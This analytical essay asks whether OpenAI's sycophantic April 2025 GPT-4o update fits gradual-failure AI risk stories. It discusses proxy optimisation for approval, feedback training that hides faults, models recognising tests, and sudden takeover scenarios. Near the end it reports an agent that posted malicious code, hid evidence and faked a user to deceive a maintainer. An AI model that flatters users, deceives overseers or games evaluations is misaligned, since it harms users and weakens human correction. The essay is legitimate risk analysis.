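OpenAI plainly optimised for measurable approval, both in training and in choosing HH, the April version, for release. Christiano was concerned with goals that are easy to measure over short periods, and OpenAI first blamed short-term feedback. The match isn't perfect, because OpenAI combined approval with other rewards, including ones for accuracy and safety, whereas in the later stages Christiano describes, the easily measured goals have more or less taken over.

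The proxy also diverged from the goal. HH won more approval while breaking OpenAI's written rule against sycophancy. The evidence that it harmed users is weaker, because nobody measured whether they were worse off than they would have been with GG, the March version that OpenAI restored. Experiments on flattering advice make such harm likely but don't show it for HH.

The quick, tidy measures of approval diverged from the goal, but users' complaints and mockery, a slower and messier form of feedback, exposed the problem in about three days.

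OpenAI's formal checks were also proxies, and none of them measured flattery, so they missed the gap much as the gradual failure stories would lead us to expect. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same weakness on a much larger scale, where an economy looks healthy on the usual statistics while it serves people less and less.

Yet the child in Cotra's analogy hires badly because she can't judge the applicants, whereas OpenAI's Model Behavior team could judge HH and thought it felt off. OpenAI was more like a child who distrusts an applicant but hires him because he did so well in the trial. This partly fits Christiano's account, in which he expects human reasoning to lose its influence over society's direction to methods honed by trial and error. A company that trusts an A/B test over its own experts has taken a small step in that direction, although the experts' reasoning was still the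 better guide here.

### Where the match is partial

In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo interprets Christiano as saying that the pressure towards measurable goals comes mainly from competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand more decisions to AI.

No public evidence shows that a rival pressured OpenAI into the April 2025 update. Competitive pressure is easier to see that October, when the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" partly because a safer model wasn't connecting with users. But competition did not consistently favour flattery. HH exposed OpenAI to public ridicule. GPT-5 remained the default although some users found it cold, and ChatGPT was growing quickly again by early 2026.

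People also seem to like only so much flattery, as Conlon and Schwardmann found. If this holds generally, competition pushes companies only as far as the amount users like best. That amount may still be more than is good for users. The experiments on quarrels suggest that it often is when people ask about their own behaviour. Competition could therefore keep a moderate level of flattery in place indefinitely without producing another HH.

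OpenAI addressed more than the immediate problem. It added tests for sycophancy, and GPT-5 behaved much better than GPT-4o in long conversations. But OpenAI never promised to stop rewarding its models for user clicks, and its newer models still overpraise people on moral questions.

These steps closely resemble those Christiano expects early in his story. OpenAI recognised the problem, promised a better proxy in the form of long-term satisfaction, and added a restriction by making personality a possible reason to block a launch. The resemblance is only weak evidence for the story, because people who think AI will turn out well expect the same steps. Cotra describes optimists as expecting researchers to get plenty of practice on milder versions of the dangerous problems, with solutions that carry over fairly easily to more powerful models. Pessimists expect little practice on the hardest problems,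 such as deliberate deception. Optimists can therefore treat April as practice that went reasonably well, though pessimists can object that the problem was an easy one.

### Where the match breaks down

People could still correct HH, the April update. Users objected at once, and OpenAI restored GG, an earlier version, within days. No AI system was in a position to object to the rollback. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, by contrast, Christiano described a future in which people can't roll changes back because almost all of the actors in the world, most of them AI systems, don't want them to.

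Some resistance came later, when users attached to GPT-4o protested its removal in August 2025 and OpenAI restored it. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' point about machines that supply affection, since people will defend a source of affection. But the protest delayed the model's retirement by only six months.

Kulveit and colleagues count consumer choice among the ways people keep the economy working for them. In April, test users' preferences helped get HH released, and other users' complaints then got it withdrawn. OpenAI listened to both groups because it needs customers. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a future in which institutions need people far less, and the episode doesn't show how a company would treat complaints from people whose business it didn't need.

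Withdrawing HH also lost OpenAI little progress, because GG kept the company's recent technical gains. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Christiano's story depends on corrections that *would* interrupt progress. He imagines some countries putting on the brakes and rapidly falling behind economically and militarily. The April episode doesn't show whether OpenAI, or anyone else, would make a correction that set them back that much.

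### The case for an ordinary bug

A sceptic can describe the episode as an ordinary product failure. OpenAI released a bad update, its customers complained, and within days it restored the old version. It then added some tests and did better with its next model. On this view, nobody lost control of anything. Managers have long been misled by proxies, as when call centre agents drop difficult calls, and the sceptic sees no reason to treat such failures as early stages of human extinction. If every such case counts as a small version of gradual failure, it's hard to say what wouldn't count.

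John Wentworth considers a version of this objection in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He agrees that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time. In his view, humanity has survived this only because wiping out the species is hard with twentieth-century capabilities. His argument therefore depends on how powerful AI systems will become.

Christiano similarly concedes that none of his concerns were new, and that in the short term the loss of control would look much like familiar problems such as corporate lobbying against the public interest. Kulveit and colleagues also draw lessons from a small incident. They discuss Sydney, the volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 and spread through news stories into the training data of later models. They say it did little actual harm, but treat it as an early example of culture that spreads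 because machines reproduce it easily.

The April episode could therefore be both an ordinary bug and an early case of gradual failure, since early cases should look ordinary. But if the early stage looks the same whether or not disaster follows, seeing it is little evidence of which will happen. The main disagreement is over whether people will still be able to find and fix such faults in systems far more capable than GPT-4o.

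Carl Shulman gave a reason to think they will in the discussion under Christiano's post. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, and would largely undo problems like the manipulation that results when Facebook maximises clicks. If they had already lost the power to do this, they would lose nearly all control, so either way the half-broken world of Christiano's first part wouldn't last long.

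OpenAI now tests its chatbots in long conversations with AI models playing the users, which gives Shulman some support. But he assumes that people who can undo click-driven manipulation will want to. OpenAI fully controlled the thumbs signal, yet by December 2025 Altman was asking for "better use of user signals".

### The argument that HH overshot

Those who see a match can reasonably reply to sceptics that OpenAI caught HH only because it flattered users so excessively. HH was so absurd that users competed to provoke it, while OpenAI put the milder GG back into service. If OpenAI had given approval slightly less weight, it might have produced a version that was only a little more flattering than GG, won its A/B test, drew no ridicule and stayed in use for months.

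A mild fault can also do more total harm than a severe one because it lasts longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that HH dangerously validated the user in 10 of every million conversations and was live for four days. A milder model that did so in 1 of every million, but was live for 100 days with the same daily traffic, would produce two and a half times as many dangerous conversations.

In his replies to readers, Christiano said that even where efforts to make AI safe fell short, people would probably avoid the most overt disasters. They might, for instance, train systems to act in ways that should lead to videos people would rate as acceptable. He worried that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, whereas HH looked bad within hours.

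Wentworth explains how training could hide faults. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on the manager's dashboard. Some developers fix errors, but others find it easier to stop the program from reporting them, and eventually the dashboard looks excellent while the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback similarly fixes some of the problems people can see and makes the rest harder to see, so nobody works on them. One commenter objected that he had assumed the method either works or fails, when it fixes some problems and hides others, and might fix enough.

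The overshoot argument depends on subtler flattery going unnoticed and doing harm. In one study, most students who repaired code with a sycophantic chatbot failed to identify the sycophancy, even though their work suffered. This is some evidence for both claims, but the sessions were short.

GG itself is a poor example of unnoticed flattery, because users had mocked earlier versions and Altman had publicly criticised more than one update. OpenAI tolerated a fault it knew about, whereas in Christiano's and Cotra's accounts the people in charge can't see the fault, which is much worse.

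The evidence of harm is also mixed. Three weeks with a mildly sycophantic chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives, and several people's delusions grew over months of conversation with versions of GPT-4o. But if Conlon and Schwardmann are right that users discount the flattery they expect, HH may have done more damage per conversation than a steadier model would. In the invented example, raising HH's figure or lowering the milder model's to account for this could reverse the comparison.

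Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to chatbots that flatter to different degrees for some months. They would ask participants whether they had noticed anything and record how the decisions they had discussed turned out. If harm rose with flattery at levels most people didn't notice, the overshoot argument would be well supported. If people noticed any flattery strong enough to harm them, complaints would be a decent safeguard and the sceptic would have the better case. No public study has done this for GG or any other version of GPT-4o.

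Without such evidence, someone could take a scandal as proof that systems go wrong and a lack of scandals as proof that the faults have become subtle, so no events could count against the story. The overshoot argument is a good reason not to feel reassured by the quick rollback, but it can't by itself show that harm continued afterward.

### Stories that end suddenly

The second part of Christiano's 2019 post describes a much faster failure. He suggests that training might by chance produce systems that seek influence. These systems would do well in training because that is a good way to gain influence, and at first they would be useful and look harmless. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, enough of them might stop cooperating at once that people couldn't recover. Cotra's Schemers follow a similar path. Christiano adds that the slow period could seem brief to an onlooker,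 with perhaps a year or so between things going badly wrong and a takeover.

The April episode is relevant only to the slow part. No public evidence suggests that HH sought power or planned to deceive anyone, and training on approval explains its behaviour without any such plan. A system trying to get past OpenAI's testers and stay in service would have had good reason to flatter people less.

Even Cotra's Sycophant, which single-mindedly pursues approval, may have more purpose than HH did, since a mere habit of praising people would produce the same conversations. Replying to Ngo, Christiano said he was fairly agnostic about whether AI systems would pursue the objectives used in training or unrelated values, and that it didn't seem to matter much. That seems right for the slow story, because a habit can mislead as many people as a motive can. The difference between a habit and a motive matters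 more for a sudden takeover, since a habit of flattery gives a model no reason to resist when its developers replace it.

In Toronto, according to Field, Christiano illustrated the danger with a very different case. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence and created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable. The agent used deception to complete a task, which is far better evidence about the sudden stories than anything HH did.

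He also said that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. This could also make the slow problem worse, because a model that recognised a sycophancy test could give the evaluator blunt answers and go on flattering everyone else. HH can't have passed OpenAI's checks that way, since they included no sycophancy test.

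*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that, if AI development continues as fast as possible, the chance of a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control and people can't stop them. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he put the risk for the next year alone nearer to 10% than 1%. But he was reacting to developments in 2026, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Neither the flattering 2025 chatbot nor its quick withdrawal gives much reason to change those figures.

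Christiano did suggest one way small failures might affect how a sudden one unfolds. He thought people might not take expensive precautions until they had a clear warning, and that if they were good at stopping small failures early, they might never get a medium-sized warning. HH was a small failure that OpenAI stopped early. That was obviously right, but it was also easy, so it gave the company little practice at fixing a model when the fix would require a large sacrifice.
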